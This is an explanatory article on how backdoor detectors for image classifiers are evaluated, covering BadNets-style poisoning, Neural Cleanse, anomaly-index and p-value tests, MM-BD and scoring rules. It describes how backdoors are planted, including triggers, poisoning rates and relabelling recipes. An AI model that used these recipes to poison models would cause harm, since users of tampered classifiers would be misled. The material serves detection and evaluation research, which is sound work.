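# Evaluating backdoor detectors on populations of clean and backdoored image classifiers

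## Backdoored image classifiers and what a detector is asked to decide

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoored classifier classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but outputs a class the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor detector is software that inspects a finished classifier, reports whether it contains a backdoor, and usually names the class that the trigger forces. Researchers measure how often a detector is right by running it on many classifiers they trained for this purpose, some with a backdoor and some without.

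Backdoors are a threat because many people who use a classifier did not train it. Training a large network takes expensive hardware, so users pay a company to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to show what a dishonest supplier of image classifiers could do.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues used a network that sorts photographs of US traffic signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the ordinary and altered pictures together. The trained model classified ordinary signs about as well as before, but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also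 stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this attack, the yellow square is the trigger, "stop" is the source class (the class whose images the attacker wants misclassified), and "speed limit" is the target class. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. This rate must exclude images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them correctly would look like a successful attack.

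The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues needed rates of 10% to 20% to plant their backdoors reliably, which meant altering 3,500 to 7,000 of the about 35,000 training images in their German traffic-sign data. Later work mostly uses lower rates. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that 1% and 5% were the most common. Much lower rates can also work. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), Yang, Miller and Kesidis planted a working backdoor at a rate of 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 training images, in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

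A buyer's natural precaution is to test the model on pictures with known labels. The table shows why this fails.

| Backdoored model | Accuracy of a clean model (%) | Accuracy of the backdoored model (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs, yellow square (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| US signs, picture of a bomb (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| US signs, picture of a flower (Gu and colleagues) | 90.0 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
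| German signs, white square (Wang and colleagues) | 96.83 | 96.51 | 97.40 |

The test pictures contain no trigger, so they never activate the backdoor. The model with the flower trigger scored slightly better than its clean counterpart. The buyer has only the one model and its score, with no clean counterpart for comparison. A closer look at the bomb model might have raised suspicion, because its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. But poor training can cause the same thing. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme on backdoor detection, that a network that keeps getting one class wrong may have a backdoor or may just be a bad network.

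### One-to-one, all-to-one and all-to-all attacks

The stop-sign attack is one-to-one, meaning it has one source class and one target class. The attack on the German traffic-sign model, which has 43 classes, is all-to-one. Its trigger, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner, makes the model assign pictures from all the other classes to a single target class. Gu and colleagues also built an all-to-all attack on a recogniser of handwritten digits, in which a few bright pixels in the corner made the model read each digit as the next one up, such as a 2 as a 3. It worked on more than 99% of the triggered digits.

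An all-to-one attack on a 43-class classifier has one target class, so a detector searching for the target has 43 candidates. A one-to-one attack also has one target, but its trigger need only work on images from one source class, and a search that allows for this has to cover 43 × 42 = 1,806 ordered pairs of classes. Yang and colleagues found that one-to-one attacks, and attacks with several but not all classes as sources, were consistently harder to detect than all-to-one attacks at similar poisoning rates.

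These two patterns can overlap. A model whose only triggered training images are stop signs may well classify a triggered warning sign as a speed limit too, although the attacker didn't intend it. To confine the backdoor to its source class, Yang and colleagues added triggered images from the other classes with their correct labels. The resulting backdoors were much harder to detect, so two evaluations of "one-to-one" attacks may be testing rather different things.

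An all-to-all attack has no single right target class, because every class is a target. A detector that answers "3" for the digit recogniser has identified what happens to a triggered 2 but nothing about the other nine digits. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) therefore describes a backdoor as a set of (source, target) pairs in which each source class has exactly one target, and requires the detector to recover the whole set. With ten classes, each class is either not a source or has one of nine targets, which allows almost ten billion different sets. The paper also notes that most earlier detectors assume an all-to-one attack. A detection rate that depends on naming the right target is thus hard to interpret without knowing which pattern the attacker used, and for all-to-all attacks the evaluator must define what counts as a right answer.

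### What the detector receives and what it must answer

Defenders can look for altered pictures and remove them before or during training, examine the trained model before it is used, or screen incoming pictures for a trigger once it is in use. Only detectors that examine the trained model are considered here. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives the example of a phone app with millions of users, none of whom has the classifier's training data. Owners of older systems whose training data are lost are in the same position. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed operate after training, although this category also includes methods that repair a model or filter its inputs.

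The detector receives the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. With these it can run any picture through the network and calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. Many detectors also need some clean, correctly labelled pictures from outside the training set. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yang and colleagues, detectors needed between none and 250 per class, and their own method used ten. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) lists several recent detectors that need no real pictures.

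The detector gets no training set and no picture containing the trigger. It usually has no clean model for the same task either because, as Xiang, Xiong and Li point out, a defender with a trustworthy model would use that one instead. Some detectors learn from a library of clean and backdoored example models. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis consider such a library unrealistic in practice, and it helps most when the attack under inspection resembles the attacks in the library.

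The detector has to decide from this material whether the model contains a backdoor and, if so, which class is its target. Wang and colleagues set both as goals in 2019, and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) still defines the task the same way. Whether the model contains a backdoor determines whether anyone should use it. Knowing the target class helps with repair, in which the defender retrains the model on pictures that contain a reconstructed trigger but have the correct labels. It also helps show whether the detector found the planted backdoor. If a detector flags a backdoored stop-sign model but wrongly names "warning" as the target, it may have reacted to an accident of training and missed the planted trigger.

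Many detectors use one calculation to decide both whether a model is backdoored and which class the backdoor targets. They compute a class score for each class, such as the size of the smallest trigger that makes the model predict that class. If one class's score is far enough from the rest, by a measure such as the anomaly index, the detector flags the model and names that class as the target. A detector can flag a backdoored model but name the wrong class, so evaluators have to decide whether to count this as a success, which Yang and colleagues do not.

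### Why the evidence has to come from many models

If a detector flags the stop-sign model and correctly names "speed limit", we learn that the detector can succeed, but very little about how often it will.

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the pictures in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed leads to a different network even when the data are identical. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) explains that two such networks can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual pictures. A detector works from the weights, so its class scores also change, and the target class may stand out clearly in one model but not in another.

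Such differences can be large even when accuracy hardly varies. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. For each model, Le and Cao then counted how many of 100 test pictures they could prove safe against any pixel change below a small limit. The average was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between models. This was their most extreme setting (on photographs of Martian frost, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 11.8 points), and the experiment involved no backdoors. It also tested changes fitted to a single picture, while a trigger has to work on many. Still, the size of the smallest trigger also depends on how far pictures lie from the boundaries between classes, and models with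 similar accuracy can evidently differ widely in that distance.

More direct evidence comes from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), in which researchers retrained CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor, using five seeds in all. For three of the four, accuracy and attack success rate varied by less than half a percentage point. Two measures of a backdoor's traces inside the network varied by about 17% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), while several others varied by 1.4% to 6.9%. Changing the target class also considerably changed the ranking of the four attacks on one of the two unstable measures. So some detectors probably give much steadier verdicts than others, depending on what they measure, and it is impossible to tell which from the test models' accuracy.

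A detector's error rate is a property of a population of models. The evaluator fixes a training recipe that specifies the data, network design, trigger, source-to-target pattern, poisoning rate and rule for choosing the target class. Each training run with a new seed draws one model from the population that the recipe could produce. The detection rate is the probability that the detector classifies a newly drawn model correctly. The unit of measurement is the model, so each model contributes one correct or incorrect result to the estimate.

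Ten thousand triggered images can measure a model's attack success rate very precisely, but the detector still returns only one verdict on that model. Running the detector again does not add another model to the sample. Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each attack, ran each detector five times on every model because the detectors start from random values, and reported the percentage correct over the 50 trials. The repeated runs show how much a detector's verdict depends on those starting values, but not how the detector would perform on an eleventh model. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on six backdoored models across five recognition tasks and flagged all six. This was a reasonable demonstration of a new method, but one or two models per task were too few to establish a detection rate for any task.

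The population also has to include clean models, because a detector that always answers "backdoored" would catch every backdoor and still be useless. When Yang and colleagues ran a published detector called BTI-DBF in its original form, it flagged every clean model they gave it. Testing it only on backdoored models would have shown a perfect detection rate and hidden this failure. They had to add a threshold before they could compare BTI-DBF with the other detectors.

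Clean models should be built and trained in the same way as the backdoored ones, but without the trigger. If the clean models had a different design or were noticeably more accurate, a detector could separate the two groups without responding to the backdoor. There must be several clean models, as well as several backdoored ones, because one seed may produce a clean model in which some class happens to look suspicious, and the next seed may not. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor.

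## How a detector scores each class and names a target

Most detectors that name a target class score each class by running a separate search for it, as Yang and colleagues point out. These detectors differ in what they search for and in how far one score must lie from the others before they flag the model. That threshold greatly affects how often they flag a clean model.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

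Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) scores each class by the size of the smallest trigger that makes the model predict that class. A trigger that makes a clean model classify every traffic sign as a speed limit would have to cover much of each image, but a small square is enough if the model has a backdoor for "speed limit". So the smallest trigger for the target class should be no larger than the one the attacker planted, while the other classes should need much larger ones.

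For each class, the detector adjusts two sets of numbers. The mask holds a value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern holds a colour for each position. Together they change a picture like this:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × pattern pixel

Where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The detector applies the same mask and pattern to every clean picture it has, and changes both in small steps to make the following sum as small as possible:

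classification loss + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The classification loss is low when the model assigns the altered pictures to the class under test. The mask's L1 norm is the sum of its values. If every value is 0 or 1, the norm is the number of pixels that the pattern replaces. The weight λ balances the trigger's effectiveness against its size, and the program adjusts λ during the search so that the finished trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures. The class score is the final mask's L1 norm, and a small score is suspicious.

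Running one search per class is slow when there are many classes. On a face recogniser with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole inspection took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the classes settled after about ten rounds of adjustment, so they could stop most searches early, finish only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones, and get the same verdict in 1.3 hours.

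The search does not necessarily recover the attacker's trigger. For a 4 × 4-pixel white square on traffic signs, the recovered mask had an L1 norm of 14.71 instead of 16 and was in the same corner. For a 24 × 24 square on portraits, a mask with a norm of 171 was enough to trigger the backdoor, compared with 576 for the original. In two face recognisers with triggers tuned to particular neurons, the recovered triggers appeared in a different part of the image and were 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals. Neural Cleanse still flagged these models because its verdict depends on the recovered trigger's size, not its resemblance to the original.

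### From 43 mask sizes to one verdict

To decide whether the smallest mask is unusually small, Neural Cleanse takes the median of all the mask sizes and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class with mask size x is

|x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Medians are useful here because one tiny mask hardly changes them, whereas it would shift a mean and inflate a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. The index is therefore roughly the number of standard deviations between a class and the median. Neural Cleanse flags a model if some class has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

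One backdoored model for the 43 German traffic signs gave a median of 64.47 and a scaled MAD (with the factor 1.4826 already included) of 13.24. The smallest mask, for class 33, had a size of 16.12. Its index was

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

This is above 2, so the detector flags the model and names class 33. The detector would have flagged any class with a mask smaller than 64.47 − 2 × 13.24 = 37.99, and only class 33 had one. The images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so forcing the model to predict a typical class meant replacing the equivalent of about 6% of the image. Forcing class 33 took about 16 pixels, the area of a 4 × 4 square.

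In the 2019 experiments, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for the matching clean ones. But a flagged model can have more than one outlying class. In the backdoored face recogniser, the true target and 23 clean classes all had an index above 2. Wang and colleagues marked all 24 as infected and argued that flagging the clean classes was a useful warning, because it was easier to force inputs into them than into the rest. An evaluator who wants a single answer can take the class with the smallest mask, which in this model was the true target.

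### Two classes, three classes and many classes

About 95% of the values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the centre, so about 2.3% of ordinary values fall beyond the cut-off on the small side. This is not quite the same as saying, as Wang and colleagues do, that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. How likely such a class is to be a backdoor target also depends on how common backdoors are. The 2.3% applies to a single class, and the detector examines every class, so the chance of at least one ordinary class falling beyond the cut-off is higher.

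With two classes, the rule can never flag anything. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved this in a few lines. Suppose the two masks have sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both sizes lie (b − a)/2 from it, so the MAD is (b − a)/2 as well. The index of the smaller mask is then

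((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 = 0.67

With only two classes, the trigger sizes cancel out of the score, so a backdoored model that needs a one-pixel trigger for one class and a thousand-pixel trigger for the other gets the same 0.67 as a clean model. Neural Cleanse classifies both as clean. An evaluation on two-class models would therefore show no false positives and a detection rate of zero.

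The test works only a little better with three classes, as in the US traffic-sign classifier with its yellow square. The median is now the size of the middle mask, and the MAD is the smaller of the gaps between it and the other two sizes. The smallest mask therefore gets an index above 2 only if its gap to the middle one is at least about three times the gap between the middle and largest masks. Suppose the masks have sizes 10, 60 and 70. The index is 50/(1.4826 × 10) = 3.4, and the detector flags the model. If the largest mask has size 80 instead, the index falls to 1.7 and the model passes, even though the suspicious class's mask hasn't changed, because the two clean classes' masks now differ more in size.

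Many classes cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Suppose that the mask sizes of a clean model are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that the detector knows its centre and spread exactly. Each class then has a 2.3% chance of falling below the cut-off, so the chance that at least one of K classes does so and causes a false alarm is 1 − 0.977^K. That is about 21% for 10 classes and 63% for 43.

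Real mask sizes do not follow this model closely. For the face recogniser, it predicts about 29 clean classes beyond the cut-off. The backdoored version came close, with 23, but the clean version had none, which would be practically impossible under the model. When Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on clean models, it raised a false alarm in 28% of runs with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 38% with the 43 traffic signs, and 90% with a 40-class collection of photographs. The number of classes is not the only cause of false alarms, but a fixed cut-off of 2 does not adjust for it.

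### The order-statistic test

A group at Penn State University that includes Xiang, Miller and Kesidis uses a test that does take it into account. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, give it in its simplest form. Their detector looks for the smallest change to the pixel values that forces each class, and takes one divided by its size as the score, so that a suspicious class has a large score. It sets the largest score, R, aside and fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve over the positive numbers, to the rest. This fitted curve is the null distribution, which describes the scores to expect from classes without a backdoor. If G(R) is the share of the null distribution that lies below R, the p-value is

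p = 1 − G(R)^K

where K is the number of classes. If p is below a threshold, usually 0.05, the detector flags the model and names the class with the score R.

The exponent K corrects for the number of classes. A single clean class scores below R with probability G(R), and K independent clean classes all do so with probability G(R)^K, so p = 1 − G(R)^K is the chance that the highest score in a clean model would be at least R. Suppose that only 1% of clean classes would score as high as the top class, so that G(R) = 0.99. This would look suspicious for a class chosen in advance, but p is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, with ten classes and 35% with 43, so the model passes in both cases. If the null distribution is right, the test flags 5% of clean models however many classes they have.

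The table translates this correction into the units of the anomaly index, using the same idealised normal scores as before.

| Number of classes | Chance that a cut-off of 2 flags a clean model (%) | Cut-off that keeps this chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 21 | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 90 | 3.28 |
| 1,283 | more than 99.9 | 3.94 |

The stricter cut-off for 43 classes would still flag the traffic-sign model, which had an index of 3.65. It would narrowly miss the backdoored face recogniser, which had an index of 3.91, because the cut-off is higher for models with more classes. Reducing false alarms therefore makes the detector less sensitive, and the loss of sensitivity grows with the number of classes.

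One trial of L-RED tested one clean and one backdoored model for each of four image datasets. The clean models had p-values between 0.15 and 0.55. Two of the backdoored models had p-values below one in a million, and the other two had p-values too small for the computer to represent. The trial shows how far apart the p-values of clean and backdoored models can be, but eight models are too few to estimate an error rate.

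The test depends on an accurate null distribution, and leaving out the highest score distorts it. If we estimate the spread of heights in a group of ten people from the nine shortest, the tallest will look more exceptional than they are. Xiang and colleagues dealt with this in their earlier detector, which scores all K(K − 1) ordered pairs of classes. An attack with one target class can affect at most K − 1 of these pairs, so they set the K − 1 highest scores aside. They then fit the null distribution to the remaining scores, treating them as only its lower part, because some of the scores set aside may be ordinary too. L-RED drops this adjustment and fits the null distribution directly to all scores except the highest.

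### MM-BD and the maximum margin

The test works with any score that is unusually large for the target class. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) scores each class by how large its margin can be made, rather than by the size of a trigger. A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the largest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. MM-BD starts from an image of random pixels and adjusts them, within the valid colour range, to make the margin of one class as large as possible. It does this from 30 random starting images and uses the largest margin it finds as the class's score. It needs no real images and makes no assumption about whether the trigger is a patch, a faint overlay or something else.

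The target class should have an unusually large maximum margin because the model overfits to the trigger. The trigger looks much the same in every altered training picture, while pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and light. Overfitting to the trigger raises the logit of the target class and lowers the others.

The paper supports this with a calculation for a simple linear model, in which adding two images adds their logits. Suppose the model classifies all its training pictures with a margin of at least τ. On an ordinary stop sign, the "stop" logit exceeds the "speed limit" logit by at least τ. On the same sign with the trigger added, "speed limit" exceeds "stop" by at least τ. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ. The calculation is only suggestive, because real networks are not linear and it sets a minimum for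 the target class but no maximum for the others.

MM-BD computes its p-value as 1 − G(R)^(K−1), whereas L-RED uses K as the exponent. If the null distribution were exactly right, this small difference would make a threshold of 0.05 flag 5.5% of clean ten-class models and 5.1% of clean 43-class models, instead of 5%.

Fitting the null distribution is a bigger source of error. With ten classes, MM-BD has only nine scores to fit it to, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged 11.3% of clean models at a threshold that should have flagged 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false positives in this experiment but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. The threshold therefore doesn't reliably predict the false-positive rate, so evaluators still have to measure it on clean models.

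### Scoring a class without comparing it with the others

Neural Cleanse and the order-statistic test both compare each class with the others, so they need enough clean classes to compare against. With two classes, the order-statistic test would have to fit its null distribution to a single score. Every class is a target in an all-to-all attack, so there are no clean scores to fit.

Neural Cleanse becomes unreliable well before that point. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs in one model, the anomaly index, which compares classes with one another, could no longer reliably identify the targets. The searches still recovered the right trigger for each target class.

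A detector can avoid this problem by comparing each class's score with a fixed threshold. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) does this for two-class models. For each clean picture of one class, its detector searches for the smallest change that makes the model put the picture in the other class, then measures the share of other pictures from the same class that the change also flips. In a clean model, the change usually works only on the picture it was made for. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find something like the trigger, which works on nearly all of them. If the average share of flipped pictures is above one half, the detector names the other class as a target.

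The one half comes from a short argument. Take two random pictures from the same class. Let M be the chance that each picture's change also flips the other, and N the chance that neither does. In the remaining cases the change works in one direction only, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. The average share of flipped pictures is therefore

M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2

This value is above one half exactly when M is larger than N. That equivalence has been proved, but the claim that N is larger in clean models rests on experiments. Because the detector judges each class separately, it can name one class, both or neither.

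A detector can also compare each class's maximum margin with a fixed cut-off. In the MM-BD experiments, the class margins of ten CIFAR-10 models with all-to-all attacks were almost completely separate from those of ten clean models. But a defender usually has no clean models to use in choosing the cut-off.

### Detectors that name no class

Some detectors compute a single score for the whole model. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat detection as an ordinary classification problem where the inputs are models. They train on models of the same design, each labeled "clean" or "poisoned". One round of the TrojAI competition, for example, supplied 288 image classifiers of three designs.

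The method flattens each model's weights into one list and looks for positions where clean and backdoored models tend to differ. It rates each position by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, and keeps the 1,000 positions whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5. Logistic regression then multiplies each of these weights by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total s into a probability that the model is backdoored, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

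Comparing models by their weights works best if the weight at a given position has the same role in every model. Most of the TrojAI image models started as copies of a standard pretrained network, so Huster and colleagues subtract that network's weights and look only at what later training changed. In models trained from random weights, the fifth neuron in one may have the same function as the eightieth in another. For these models, Huster and colleagues sort the weights within each layer by value, which loses the positions but makes the lists comparable.

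Even cruder statistics contain some information. Huster and colleagues computed one number per layer, the overall size of its weights, and trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on these numbers. It classified 64% of unseen models correctly, although the average weight size on its own did no better than guessing. The researchers offer no strong explanation for why these numbers reveal a backdoor. The numbers also don't identify a target class, because all the classes share the layers in the middle of a network.

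Unlike the other layers, the final layer has a separate set of weights for each class. The detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* uses only this layer. During training, each altered picture pushes the target class's final weights towards the features that the trigger produces, or raises the constant that the model adds to that class's logit. The detector computes several statistics of these numbers for each class, such as their average and quartiles, and combines them into an anomaly score. It compares the scores of all classes with a profile typical of clean models, and if the model looks backdoored, it names the class with the highest score as the target. The inspection takes about a millisecond. A detector needs a score for each class to name a target, and it can compute these scores from the weights alone.

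Huster and colleagues evaluate their detector by ROC-AUC and by cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. On a backdoored model, a detector scores 0.11 if it gives a 90% probability of a backdoor, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%. Cross-entropy therefore penalises confident mistakes, whereas ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models. Both measures cover only whether the model has a backdoor. A detector that names no class has no wrong-target rate, and its detection rate can only be an alarm rate.

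The MM-BD experiments counted a detection as successful only if the detector also named the right target class. One competing detector, META, learns from example models and reports only whether a model is backdoored. Its score of 83% on CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger must therefore be an alarm rate. Comparing it with the detection rates in the same table for detectors that also had to name the target can be misleading.

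## Correct, wrong-target, missed: how outcomes are counted

A detector that names a target class can make more kinds of error than a detector that only labels models as clean or backdoored. If the model is clean, the detector either passes it or raises a false alarm. If the model is backdoored, the detector can flag it and name the true target class, flag it and name another class, or pass it as clean. The table shows how two scoring rules count these five outcomes.

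| Model | Verdict | Outcome | Yes/no scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Correct pass | Right | Right |
| Clean | Backdoored | False positive | Wrong | Wrong |
| Backdoored | Backdoored, true target named | Correct detection | Right | Right |
| Backdoored | Backdoored, another class named | Wrong-target detection | Right | Wrong |
| Backdoored | Clean | Miss | Wrong | Wrong |

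Yes/no scoring and strict scoring differ only in how they count wrong-target detections. The TrojAI programme used yes/no scoring. According to Reese and colleagues, each detector returned a number between 0 and 1 for each model, and the evaluators compared it with 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, regardless of the target class. Yang and colleagues use strict scoring.

Suppose an evaluator tests a detector on ten clean and ten backdoored models, each with ten classes. The detector labels eight of the clean models as clean and flags the other two as backdoored. It reports the true target class for six of the backdoored models, reports a wrong class for two, and misses two.

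| Measure | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2/10 | 20 |
| Alarm rate | (6 + 2)/10 | 80 |
| Strict detection rate | 6/10 | 60 |
| Yes/no accuracy | (8 + 6 + 2)/20 | 80 |
| Target-aware accuracy | (8 + 6)/20 | 70 |

"Detection accuracy" could reasonably refer to any of the last four numbers, so it helps to check which one a paper means. Yang and colleagues use the term for both the strict detection rate on backdoored models and the share of clean models that pass. A detection accuracy of 96% in their clean-model column therefore means a false-positive rate of 4%.

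The two overall accuracies also depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested a detector on ten clean and 40 backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text. The detector was right about 47 of the 50, or 94%. A detector that flagged every model would have scored 80% on that set and 50% on the ten clean and ten backdoored models above. The false-positive rate and the detection rate don't depend on the mix, because each covers only one kind of model.

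### Right answers by luck

A detector that flags every model and names a class at random has an alarm rate of 100% regardless of the number of classes. Its strict detection rate is about 10% with ten classes and 2.3% with the 43 German traffic signs.

BTI-DBF came close to this in the CIFAR-10 tests by Yang and colleagues. Even with a threshold, it flagged every clean model at the more sensitive of the two settings they tried, and its strict detection rate ranged from 4% to 100% depending on the attack. Its alarm rate was probably near 100% for every attack, so it would not have shown these differences.

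More accurate detectors can also be lucky. A detector may flag a backdoored model because of some accident of training, without having found the trigger, and the class it names may happen to be the target. The number of wrong-target detections gives an estimate of how often this happens. Suppose the detector flags G backdoored models in this way, and the evaluator chose each model's target at random from K classes. The named class then matches the target with probability 1/K, so we should expect G/K lucky hits and G(K − 1)/K wrong-target detections. Dividing one by the other gives

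lucky hits ≈ wrong-target detections / (K − 1)

In the worked example, this estimate is 2/9, or about 0.2, so luck probably explains little of the six correct detections. If the models had only two classes, the estimate would be 2/1 = 2, and a third of the correct detections could be luck. The detector that flags everything and guesses among ten classes is expected to name nine wrong targets for every correct one, so luck accounts for its entire strict detection rate.

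This works even if the detector favors some classes. A detector that always guesses "bird" will still match a random target one time in ten. But the evaluator must have varied the target across models. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a detector of the same name, used class 33 as the target in its main traffic-sign models and class 1 in its main models for ImageNet, a large photo collection. If class 33 looked suspicious in every traffic-sign model, backdoored or not, a detector could name it every time without finding a trigger. An evaluator can check for this by recording which class the detector ranks first in the clean models.

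The guessing rate also helps in judging a low score. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) used ordinary objects as triggers instead of patterns added to an image file. They searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear next to other things, such as jeans, wheels and chain-link fences. To plant a backdoor with jeans as the trigger, they took photos of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas that also contained jeans, and relabelled them as the target class. They did this for six combinations of trigger and classes, most with about ten classes. Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the resulting models.

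Naming a random class in every model would have scored about 10%, so Neural Cleanse was of little use here. We can't tell from its 16% score whether it passed most of the other models as clean or flagged them but named the wrong class. A lower cut-off might help in the first case but not in the second, because the search itself would be finding the wrong thing.

The same table gives a much higher figure, 65%, for a defence called Spectral Signatures, but this is the share of altered training pictures that the defence identified, not a share of models. When Wenger and colleagues removed the pictures it had flagged and retrained, the attack success rate fell by only 4% on average.

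### When a detector names several classes

So far, each flagged model has had one named class, but Neural Cleanse can flag several classes in one model. The evaluator then has to decide whether the true target plus a few others counts as correct. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, recorded these cases separately. They trained 200 CIFAR-10 models, 50 of them clean, and 172 traffic-sign models, 43 of them clean. Each backdoored model had one target and a small square trigger. The table shows what Neural Cleanse found in the backdoored models.

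| Models | Trigger size (pixels) | Only the true target | True target and others | Only other classes | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 × 1 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 47 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 49 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 1 × 1 | 14 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2 × 2 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 3 × 3 | 39 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When Dong and colleagues compute overall accuracy, they count a detection as successful if the flagged classes include the true target. By this rule, Neural Cleanse was correct on all 172 traffic-sign models, including the clean ones. But it flagged the true target alone in only 80 of the 129 backdoored models, or 62%. It never flagged only wrong classes, so its wrong-target rate was zero. If the evaluators had allowed only one answer per model, some of the models with extra flagged classes might have counted as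 wrong-target detections, since the true target doesn't always have the smallest trigger.

The counting rule can also change which detector looks better. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 95%, and B3D, the paper's new detector, which searches for triggers using only the model's outputs, had 97.5%. If an extra named class counts as an error, each detector is correct on 178 of the 200 models, or 89%. They tie because B3D raised six fewer false alarms on clean models, while Neural Cleanse named the target alone in six more of the backdoored ones.

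There are reasons to accept extra classes flagged alongside the true target. Dong and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 model whose planted target was class 0, but for which B3D had also flagged class 9. They concluded that the model really did have a second backdoor, and they suggest that planting a backdoor for one class can create weaknesses in others. Guo and colleagues also treat the true target plus extra classes as a useful result, because removing an additional trigger does not harm the repaired model's accuracy. They consider flagging only wrong classes much less useful, since it could lead an analyst to take the wrong action.

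The problem with accepting extra classes is that a long enough list always contains the target. A detector that named all 43 traffic signs would pass the test used by Dong and colleagues on every backdoored model. One solution is to score the list itself. *CLIP-Inspector* does this with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of named classes that are targets, with recall, the share of targets that the detector names:

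F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags the one true target class and three others has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.4. In the *CLIP-Inspector* tests, the new detector had an average F1 of 0.92 and Neural Cleanse had 0.06.

Another solution is to rank the classes by suspicion and check where the target ranks. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports the share of models in which the target ranks first and the share in which it ranks in the top three. Counting more of the top-ranked classes raises the success rate of random guessing. With ten classes, a random ranking puts the target in the top three 30% of the time.

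### Why the right class matters for repair

The target class a detector names matters when the owner wants to keep the model and remove the backdoor. If the owner will throw away any flagged model, a wrong target does no harm.

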